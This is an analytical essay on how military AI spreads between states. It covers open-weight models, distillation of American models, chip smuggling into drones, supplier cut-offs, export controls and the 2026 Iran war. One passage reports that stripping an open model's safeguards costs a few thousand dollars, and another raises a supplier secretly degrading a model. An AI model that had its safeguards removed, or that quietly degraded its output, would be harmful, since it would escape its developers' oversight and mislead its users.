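The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, programmers produced modified versions within weeks. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a Chinese team, including members of the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. The team had described the tool in a paper that June. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban.

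Many Chinese laboratories also started from Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. They now publish strong models of their own. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

China's armed forces have moved to these domestic models too. In October 2024 they issued a notice seeking models from the Chinese company Zhipu to run on an office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A year later, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one unit that wanted DeepSeek for translating, writing documents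 and analyzing flight paths, and another that wanted it in a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from such documents how widely the army uses AI.

Several studies have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds the day when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the gap over time on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of task that each kind of model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the gap for hacking and other cyber tasks, as does Britain's AI Security Institute, whose figure appears in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching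 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Ability tested | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cyber tasks, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |

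Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap to the strongest unreleased models may therefore be wider than in his figures. All these measurements are a poor guide to performance on narrow military jobs such as recognising a tank in an infrared picture, which depend heavily on having the right training images.

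A lag of three or four months is short by military standards. ChatGPT took almost seven months to reach the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform after OpenAI announced it. A force that took that long to install every new model would lose the whole benefit of access to the best ones.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the risk of misuse irreversible. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, reports that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

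But a downloaded model does not include everything its developer had. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so a user can modify the model more easily than build its successor. The largest models also need a lot of hardware. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. An army with few chips would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

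### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers, sometimes including the reasoning behind them. The student needs less computing power, and its owner can run it on a closed military network.

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The fuller text in *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (Aaj News, 2026) explains how one Beijing intelligence and cyber unit used a US model. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to do the same job inside military networks. They published the paper in 2025, when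 GPT-3.5 was more than two years old and far from the best model available.

Other papers in the review use distillation only to make a model smaller. China's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and support targeting decisions after losing its radio link. Any army that wants to run AI on a small drone has to make the model small enough to fit, and it can do this by distilling its own model.

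Companies distil on a much larger scale. In September 2026 America's NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, from American models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls this the core of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot, one of the six, had denied in July that it used distillation to build Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, the gap between open and closed models is small partly because these companies have access to American models, and it could widen if American companies found a reliable way to block that access.

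Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used a Claude model to generate training data for software that monitors social media. Trevor Koverko, whose company sells AI data, told Reuters that distilled models, which are trained on the output of stronger models, remain less capable than the originals. That may not matter much to a military user with one narrow task.

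### Chips and drone parts

Russia puts American AI hardware into its drones without buying it from the United States. Nvidia sells small Jetson computers to makers of robots and cameras. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding one in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets on its own. The Jetson was part of a minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop. The drone compares the view from its camera with stored pictures of the ground, so it can navigate when jammers block satellite signals. Russian developers still had to write or adapt the software for this.

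Western governments have banned such exports to Russia, but a Jetson can cost only a few hundred dollars, fits in a pocket and passes through many resellers. Data-centre chips are easier to track because they are larger and much more expensive, but Chinese military buyers ask for them too. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. A Reuters analysis, summarised by The Decoder, found references to Nvidia's A100, another restricted chip, in 35 patent filings.

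Parts also flow from China to its rivals. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. In December 2025 the American government restricted new foreign-made drone models and components. Steckler warns that mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components "that don't yet exist", so such a restriction could slow American forces before it helps them.

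### Finished weapons and allied systems

Buying a complete weapon is the quickest way to obtain one that is hard to make. Turkey, China and Iran export cheaper armed drones, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, and ADF Magazine reports that more than a third of Africa's armed forces have acquired drones. The Ethiopian government used Chinese, Turkish and other drones in the Tigray war of 2020–22. NANHRI, a network of African human rights institutions, calls it the first African conflict in which a government deployed such a varied collection of drones.

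The results have been mixed. Many analysts credit drones with helping Ethiopia halt the Tigrayan advance on its capital in late 2021. But a second article from the Modern War Institute finds that African states have bought more drones each year since 2015 without dramatically shifting the balance against the armed groups they fight. Civilian deaths from drone and air strikes in Africa rose from 149 in 2020 to 1,418 in 2023, according to Bloomberg figures cited by ADF Magazine. Armed groups now use drones too. In February 2026 the M23 rebels used one to strike an international airport at Kisangani, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

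Allies can transfer systems that they would not sell to everyone. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, for its Allied Command Operations. NATO called the purchase one of the fastest in its history and said it took six months from defining the requirement to acquiring the system. American forces had already spent years improving Maven in exercises and operations, so NATO avoided most of that work. But the purchase could not include members' data, and each government still decides what to share with the alliance.

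### Copying a captured weapon

The United States copied an Iranian drone because the design was cheap to build. Russia began firing Iranian Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022, and American officials have said that their forces obtained a Shahed and reverse-engineered it. The American version, LUCAS, is smaller than the Shahed and carries a lighter warhead. SpektreWorks makes it for about $35,000 per drone. LUCAS flew in combat against Iran in early 2026, about three and a half years after Russia had shown what such drones could do in large numbers.

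The Shahed drone is easy to copy. It has a propeller and a small piston engine, and many of its electronic parts come from civilian markets. American engineers already knew how to build better guidance and communications than Iran's, so they mainly needed the layout and the idea that a slow, cheap drone was worth having.

Copying is harder when the captured weapon is more advanced than anything the copier can make. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 and later built drones of the same shape, one of which Israel shot down in 2018. There is little public evidence that Iran also reproduced the American drone's sensors or stealth, which is consistent with the Gillis' argument about complex weapons.

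Russia obtained the Shahed through an agreement with Iran that included help with production. Russia set up a factory in Tatarstan, where it first assembled Iranian kits and then gradually replaced the Iranian parts with its own. It was firing Russian-assembled Shaheds by 2023, long before LUCAS appeared, because Iran had supplied production knowledge that engineers cannot get from wreckage.

### What buyers still need from the supplier

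A buyer may own a weapon but be unable to modify it. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) writes that France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment in India's French-made Rafale fighters, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. AI makes this dependence worse if the buyer needs frequent updates. An army that cannot retrain its recognition software must wait for the supplier whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

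Systems that run on a cloud service also need a connection, electricity and an intact data centre. During the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A state may lack full control even over computers on its own territory, because American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

Access to data can end just as suddenly. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and the American satellite company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users of a government-funded image service. Ukraine kept its own drones and software but lost information that helped it choose distant targets. In 2026 another American company, Planet Labs, withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

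Suppliers themselves sometimes refuse service, though this does much less harm to a customer that has another supplier ready. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, in the area. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The newspaper also reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

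### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 shows that even the richest military customer can depend on a supplier's consent. Anthropic wanted to prevent the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected those limits and in March designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. OpenAI agreed within hours to take over.

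Anthropic sued. A federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while a parallel case continued. The two sides later resumed talks. By early May the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models and services on classified networks.

Gupta argues that if Washington can put this much pressure on an American company, it could also make one stop supplying a foreign army, which would have no comparable right to go to court. She also fears a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a service or quietly makes a model less accurate during a war.

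The dispute is weak evidence for that fear. Anthropic was trying to limit what its own government could do, and Claude remained in use at American headquarters during the war with Iran. Gupta gives no example of a supplier secretly degrading a model for a foreign army. The Starlink, Maxar and Microsoft cases are better evidence because in each one a company withheld a service from a foreign force, although it did so openly.

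The Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude is just as relevant to smaller states. A new supplier can sign a contract in hours, but connecting its model to classified systems takes much longer. A force can reduce the risk of a long delay by building its software to accept several models and testing the substitutes before it needs them.

Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because an army that downloads one can keep using it indefinitely and the supplier cannot switch it off. But the army cannot count on getting the next version. The House committees report that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how these models behave.

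### Choices in Europe, the Gulf and Africa

European governments want to depend less on the United States but still buy American systems. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, finds that many states are now willing to pay more, or accept less mature technology, to control it themselves. France has made this choice for language models. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to run models from the French company Mistral on French infrastructure. But France also belongs to NATO, whose operational command now uses the American system Maven.

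A state that builds its own AI model can still depend on foreign chips. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, but its national model project runs on Nvidia hardware. India has deployed more than 38,000 AI chips, all of them foreign. This dependence is less immediate than relying on a foreign cloud service, because a state can keep using the chips it already holds after a supplier stops selling. It becomes serious when the state needs to expand or replace its equipment.

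Gulf states can afford to buy from several countries, and have done so. The United Arab Emirates bought Chinese armed drones when the United States would not sell it American ones. For AI, it turned from China towards the United States. G42, the country's main AI company, removed Chinese equipment to reassure Washington, and in November 2025 the American government approved sales to G42 of advanced Nvidia chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of the latest model. Saudi Arabia ordered Turkish Akinci drones in 2023 under a deal that included domestic production. Such agreements reduce some kinds of dependence, but the Emirates got its chips by accepting American conditions on who else it could work with.

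African states have less bargaining power. Defence Watch Africa's *Military AI Adoption and Africa's Strategic Choice* (2026) recommends that, before buying, they set procurement rules, keep control of their data and make commanders accountable. Its example is a border camera whose pictures pass through software before an intelligence officer sees them. If a foreign company stores those pictures and trains its product on them, the buyer gives away the data it would need to build a replacement.

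### American controls on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but its policy has changed repeatedly since 2025.

- In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.
- In May it dropped a rule that would have capped chip sales to much of the world.
- In July it agreed to allow H20 sales again.
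- In December it opened the way for approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much stronger chip.

Dotterrer notes that eighteen of the world's twenty largest AI computing clusters then mainly used chips from the same generation as the H200. China, meanwhile, has told its AI laboratories to use fewer foreign chips.

These controls work poorly against small military purchases. One of the models the Chinese laboratory wanted to run on its sixteen H100s has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. Two H100s can hold that in memory, and all sixteen would fit in two servers. Sixteen chips are far easier to smuggle than the thousands needed to train a leading model.

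The better argument for the controls is therefore indirect. McFaul and Bresnick point out that commercial laboratories build China's most capable models and the army then uses them, so slowing the laboratories should eventually slow the army. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replies that the Chinese military does not need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them. The procurement requests contradict the claim that the military has no interest in American chips, but they do not show how many it received.

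The controls have had some effect on Chinese companies, which cite limited computing power as a reason to make models smaller and cheaper. But the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, and it trailed the best public American model by about three months. Nobody can know whether, without the controls, the gap would be even smaller or China would have spent less on its own chips.

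### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that is already public.

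As written, China's draft export rules would do little to restrict the ways foreign armies most often get Chinese AI. Armies could keep the models they have already downloaded, and open-source exports would get a simpler licensing procedure. The rules would mainly affect future models, because Beijing could decide which ones foreign customers may install on their own computers. ChinaTalk, in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, even before a final list takes effect. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

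### Drone export rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime limited American sales of large drones much more than it limited the spread of drones, because China and Turkey sold to the buyers instead. The United States has since loosened its interpretation of the regime. In September 2025, the State Department said it would review exports of large drones in much the same way as exports of crewed aircraft.

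The regime's strictest limits also do not cover the drones that armies now use most. An FPV drone carries a few kilograms over a short distance. A Shahed can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead typically weighs around 50 kilograms, a tenth of the regime's payload threshold.

Export controls on a single part can have a temporary effect. In October 2020, Canada suspended exports of cameras for Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drones after evidence that Azerbaijan was using the drones against Armenian forces. The next month, the Turkish company Aselsan tested a replacement camera on a TB2. It was heavier, but Turkey kept exporting the TB2. Canada's suspension raised Turkey's costs and gave it a strong reason to develop the part itself.

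### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also tried to agree on how armed forces should use AI. In 2023, the Netherlands started a series of summits on the subject, known as REAIM (Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain). Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, report that about 60 states endorsed each of the texts from the 2023 and 2024 summits, but only 35 endorsed the text from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. The United States and China did not endorse the 2026 text.

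Endorsements of the process fell by about two fifths over 17 months. Gupta overstates this as a loss of half the participants in a year, and treats endorsement as attendance. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall largely to political uncertainty, since governments unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign statements that a great power might oppose. The fall does not necessarily mean that 25 states have rejected the principles they accepted before.

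Even full support would not have slowed the spread of military AI much. The texts are non-binding calls for things such as compliance with the laws of war, and they do not ban selling drones or publishing models. Horowitz and Kahn want the summits to help smaller states learn to use AI safely and to share good practice, which could well lead more armed forces to adopt AI.

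## Does AI narrow or widen the gaps between militaries?

Governments have not stopped military AI from spreading, but its spread could make armed forces less equal. A small state may get a good language model in the same year that a large one learns to run thousands of copies of it. Some gaps could also narrow while others widen. The United States and China could draw level while both pull further ahead of Europe, and armed groups with cheap drones could become more dangerous to all of them.

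### Horowitz's two scenarios

In his 2018 article, Horowitz described two ways AI might spread but did not predict which would happen. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as recognising images.

In the commercial scenario, the AI that armed forces need is close to what civilian companies already make. Companies sell across borders, rivals copy profitable products, and some developers give their tools away, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Training a model takes a lot of hardware, but the trained model is software that is easy to copy and needs far less computing power to run. Followers therefore catch up quickly, and the first mover has little time to benefit. Horowitz thought this would resemble the late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel and chemicals, which involved many countries, more than the two-sided race to the Moon.

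If rival forces have software of similar quality, they will look for an advantage elsewhere. Horowitz thought they might compete by fielding more robots and drones, and by training and planning better. The results could still be very unequal, as they were in 1940, when Germany defeated France although the two had similar technology.

In the military-only scenario, the most valuable uses have no civilian equivalent. Horowitz's main example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Building it may require classified information, and it has to withstand enemy hacking and deception. High computing costs could also limit development to the richest states and companies. Early adopters would then keep their advantage for longer. Horowitz expected this to concentrate competition among the United States, China and Russia, and to make failing to reorganise more damaging.

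Parts of both scenarios have come true. Open-weight models and small drones have spread much as the commercial scenario implies, while targeting networks still depend on military satellites and secret data. But Horowitz's point that trained models are cheap to run no longer holds for the largest ones. A drone can carry an image-recognition model on a small computer, but a language model that works through long tasks needs a lot of computing power each time it is used. A state can now own a copy of such a model and still be unable to use it widely.

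### The case that the American lead is disappearing

Scharre (2026), a defence analyst at CNAS, makes the levelling argument forcefully in his Foreign Affairs article *Losing the War of the Future*. Early in the Cold War, the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. From the 1970s it developed stealth aircraft, precision weapons and satellite navigation, and held long leads in all three. In 2014 the Pentagon hoped that robotics and AI would provide another such lead. Scharre thinks they cannot, because cheap drones need no special technology and Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months. He describes the situation as "essentially technological parity".

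He also argues that AI now spreads faster than any armed force can absorb it, so what matters is who adopts a new capability first, regardless of who invented it. He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the technology gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 averaged less than three years. A lead of three months, or even eighteen, would be unremarkable by that standard. The comparison is rough, because a year of progress in AI may matter more than a year of progress in tanks did.

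Horowitz's later remarks mostly support Scharre. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he described an era of "precise mass", in which almost anyone can afford accurate weapons in large numbers. For the previous forty years, each new precision weapon had tended to cost more than the last. He also worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs first but China would adopt them faster. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, he said that the Pentagon had been slow to expand even proven uses of AI.

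*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) goes further, describing an "increasingly anarchic distribution of military power" across many countries and even private companies. But it attributes this to the decline of the West and the rise of China, so it is weak evidence that AI is narrowing the gaps between militaries.

Scharre's own recommendations are hard to reconcile with his claim of parity. He wants tighter controls on chip exports because he expects a country's total computing power to determine its strength in AI, much as factories determined military strength in the industrial age. If he is right about that, the United States still has a large advantage in how much AI it can run, though not in the quality of each model.

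### The case for a lasting lead

One argument that AI widens the gaps between militaries is that some countries have far more computing power than others. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. If both groups ran the same model, the American companies could run about seven times as many copies. An armed force with that much capacity could check every satellite image instead of a sample, or test hundreds of versions of a plan.

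The sevenfold figure overstates the military advantage. Most of those computers serve civilian customers, and the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. Extra computing capacity also helps less once something else limits operations. Maven, for example, could already process many more targets a day than American forces struck in Iran.

The financial advantage may not last either. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, notes that investors increasingly question the cost of AI infrastructure. It suggests that a market correction could shift attention from expensive frontier models (the most capable available) to cheaper open ones, which would let smaller countries compete by using AI well. But the correction may not happen, and a crash could also leave the richest companies with even less competition.

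A stronger argument for a lasting lead is that AI can speed up AI research. The laboratory with the best model uses it to design and test the next one. If the laboratory also has the most computing power, it can run more experiments than its rivals and finish its next model sooner. That model improves the research again, so the lead grows with each round.

A lead can become more valuable even if it stays the same length in months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as METR found, the models of a follower three months behind can complete tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's can. If faster research cut the doubling time to one month, the follower's models could complete tasks only an eighth as long.

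How far a leader can pull ahead depends on whether followers can keep learning from it. Rivals can train on the answers of a company's best model if the company sells access to it, but not if the company keeps it for its own research. The three-month lag of open-weight models doesn't suggest a runaway lead, but that figure excludes unreleased models, where such a lead would appear first.

Horowitz doubts that anyone will cross a finish line in AI. He told ChinaTalk that the idea assumes that abilities will jump at a single moment and that coming second is worth nothing. He expects abilities to keep growing without such a jump, which would give rivals time to follow. This is a good argument against claims of a sudden and permanent lead, but a weaker one against a lead that grows steadily, because a temporary advantage can decide a war.

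### Four uses that may spread differently

The two arguments are partly about different kinds of AI.

| Use | What followers can get quickly | What holds them back | Probable effect on military gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drone guidance | Software, cameras and small computers | Mass production, recent pictures of targets | Narrows them, even for armed groups |
| Targeting software | A capable AI model | Satellites, secure networks, trained staff | Narrows the gap between the United States and China, but may widen the gap with states that have few sensors |
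| Cyber operations | Models that find and exploit software flaws, after some months | Early access to the best models, skilled operators | Gives the leader a short advantage |
| Frontier models | Open-weight models a few months behind | Computing power | Narrows the gap in quality more than the gap in quantity |

AI guidance helps the least skilled drone pilots most. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that elite Ukrainian pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 per cent of the time, average pilots perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, and pilots with AI guidance more than 80 per cent. On those figures, the software gives an average pilot at least four times as many hits but an elite pilot only about a tenth more. Bondar's estimate for skilled pilots is lower, which would mean they gain more from the software, but still less than average pilots do. An army with no time to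 train experts therefore benefits more than one that already has them.

Leading militaries may keep an advantage in harder kinds of autonomy. Horowitz thinks cities are the last place where autonomous weapons would be useful, because telling targets from civilians is much harder there than at sea. According to Joshi, Britain's Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspects that armed forces are underestimating how fast AI will advance, but accepts that designing and building the aircraft could still take until then.

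The richest military does not lead in every use of AI. Scharre writes that Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. The records of Maven and Replicator suggest that the United States is strongest in software that uses data from expensive sensors and weakest in the cheap hardware that its rivals can copy most easily.

Scharre expects every armed force and non-state group to have access to AI tools like those American planners used against Iran. That is plausible for the language model but not for the whole targeting system, because a group without satellites or radar has much less data to put into it.

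Staff also have to know when to distrust the software. Horowitz described research with Lauren Kahn on automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. People who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it, people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and people who knew more judged it more accurately. A force that downloads a model and gives its officers a short course could easily end up with officers who trust the model too much.

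In cyber operations, a company can lengthen a lead by keeping a model private. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model publicly, but gave selected technology companies access so they could find and fix software flaws. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated in April 2026 that the most advanced cyber abilities of that time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. Scharre hopes that restricting the best models could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months.

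Later evidence suggests this is optimistic, since Zhipu's newest model roughly matched Mythos Preview in one developer's test only five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Other cyber skills may spread more slowly. Five months still helps defenders, because a flaw they fix in that time stays fixed when others get the same abilities.

### What armed forces are doing with AI

In late 2023 and early 2024, all 25 countries in a survey of defence AI were interested in the technology and were using it for similar purposes. The survey covered the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, as well as smaller forces such as those of Estonia and Singapore. The most common uses were uncrewed vehicles and surveillance, and almost half the countries used AI to predict when equipment would need repair. Russia and Ukraine had fielded it for nearly identical tasks.

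Most countries were running experiments or single projects with military AI, and very few of these had become regular procurement programmes. Nearly all the armed forces wanted to use AI to do their existing work better, rather than to find a new way to fight. None had moved well ahead of the others, and the leaders had not yet turned better technology into the kind of military innovation that would give them a long lead.

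But countries with similar aims differed in their abilities. Annual spending on defence AI ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars to almost $5 billion, although countries define the term so differently that the totals are hard to compare. Many forces copied American organisations and concepts, sometimes without understanding them well. Taiwan, for example, based an ambitious but poorly thought-out AI-pilot project on an American programme.

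A strong civilian technology sector did not guarantee success either. Estonia is known for its digital government, but its armed forces were conservative and focused on immediate needs. Taiwan's commercial and defence companies worked separately, so the armed forces had little access to commercial talent, and South Korea had a similar problem. These cases further qualify the industrial dependency hypothesis.

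More recent sources cover more countries but in less depth. By June 2026 the *Global Military AI Tracker* listed 54 of its 73 countries as having an official strategy or policy relevant to military AI. All 73 had some documented military AI activity, but its compilers included some countries because of that activity, so the total is weak evidence of how far AI has spread.

IBM's *Defense and Intelligence in the AI era*, based on the views of leaders in NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, forecasts that spending will more than double by 2028. It finds that AI for command, logistics, intelligence and cyber operations is still mostly being evaluated or piloted. IBM sells technology to governments, so it has an interest in telling them they have more to do, but its finding agrees with the earlier survey.

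America's allies worry about falling behind the United States. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian research institute, describes American dominance in both the AI industry and the military use of AI, and uneven adoption among European members of NATO. It calls for European forces to be able to use AI, especially the most advanced models, without American help. Washington also stresses speed, while European governments put more weight on safety and accountability. If moving fast brings military gains, that difference could widen the gap even where both sides can buy the same software.

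Official plans for military AI have therefore spread much faster than its use at scale. Comparing countries by whether they have a strategy makes them look more equal than they are. There is the least evidence about the poorest forces, since the 25-country survey included no countries from Africa or Latin America.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The war between the United States and Iran was a test in combat, but it is difficult to interpret. Fighting lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. Scharre counts more than 13,000 American strikes in those 39 days, close to the Pentagon's count of targets. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars, and seven American service members died.

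Supporters of the widening argument can point to the American air campaign against Iran, which could not stop the strikes. Scharre thinks the campaign probably involved the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield. American forces often redirected aircraft in flight, and staff used AI to rank targets and put together groups of aircraft and weapons to attack them.

Scharre focuses on the costs instead. If each Iranian drone cost $35,000, all 4,400 would have cost about $154 million, roughly half the price of the one E-3 early-warning aircraft the United States lost. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much as a drone. The United States used roughly half its Patriot interceptors and between 50 and 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles. Replacing them will take years, leaving American forces more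 vulnerable in Asia and Europe as well.

But missiles did the worst damage that Scharre describes, destroying the E-3 and striking five refuelling aircraft. Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel in 1991, long before modern military AI. Scharre also says most drones today are flown remotely or use simple automation, such as following a programmed route. Iran's attacks are therefore good evidence that accurate long-range weapons have become widely available, but weak evidence that AI has made armed forces more equal.

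The attacker's cost advantage could also shrink. Merops, a newer American interceptor, costs about $15,000, less than half as much as a $35,000 drone. But some estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at only $7,000. At that price, the defender would still pay about twice as much as the attacker, even if every interceptor hit.

It is just as hard to say how much AI helped the United States. American aircraft dominated the skies through what Scharre calls traditional airpower, and they had bombed Iraq on a similar scale in 2003 without Maven. Nobody can measure AI's effect by repeating the 2026 campaign without it.

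The two sides also had different aims. When Scharre wrote in June, Iran's government was still in power and still had tight control of the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives. Hitting thousands of targets does not necessarily make a government give in, and Iran could frustrate its opponent by surviving and threatening ships near its own coast. The war supports the argument that AI widens the gaps between militaries if success is measured by targets struck, but it supports the argument that AI narrows them if success is measured by objectives achieved.

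Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea is a second case of a weaker force holding off a stronger one. Scharre credits Ukraine with sinking 13 Russian ships in two years, using anti-ship missiles and drone boats that cost about $300,000 each. In both wars the weaker side fought close to home, so neither case shows that cheap weapons let a small state project power far from its territory.

The Iran war is least useful for judging the gap between the United States and China. Iran had no AI industry comparable to America's, whereas China could combine large numbers of missiles and drones with AI models nearly as good as America's.

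### How long a lead has to last

The length of a first-mover advantage depends on how much later the rival gets the technology and on how long each side takes to adopt it:

advantage = delay in the rival's access + the rival's adoption time − the leader's adoption time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival gets a new model three months after the leader. If both need 24 months to adopt it, the leader can use it three months before the rival. If the rival needs only 12 months, it can use the model nine months before the leader. Stretching the rival's initial delay to 18 months, as Scharre hopes to do, would put the leader six months ahead of this faster rival.

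People who expect a lasting lead in military AI must show that followers are getting the best AI later than before, or that they take longer to put it to use. They must also show what the leader can do with the extra time. Six months might be long enough to repair important software, or to win a war that starts in that period, but too short to retrain an army. The most convincing evidence would be an important military task that one force performs with AI and that a well-equipped rival still cannot perform a year or two later.

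A downloaded model or a published strategy helps a weaker military catch up only if its units fight better as a result. People who expect AI to narrow the gaps between militaries therefore need cases where AI helped a weaker force against a stronger one, and where missiles, geography or the stronger side's limited aims do not explain the result equally well. AI-guided drones in Ukraine are the best candidate, but Russia also has autonomous drones, which cancels out some of the benefit.

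Better records would help, and Scharre wants the Pentagon to track how much computing power its networks have, how much of it staff use, and whether AI makes their work faster and more accurate. Rivals are unlikely to publish the same figures. Horowitz warned in 2018 that a country's AI progress is much harder to observe than the building of an aircraft carrier, and that governments would tend to assume the worst about their competitors.
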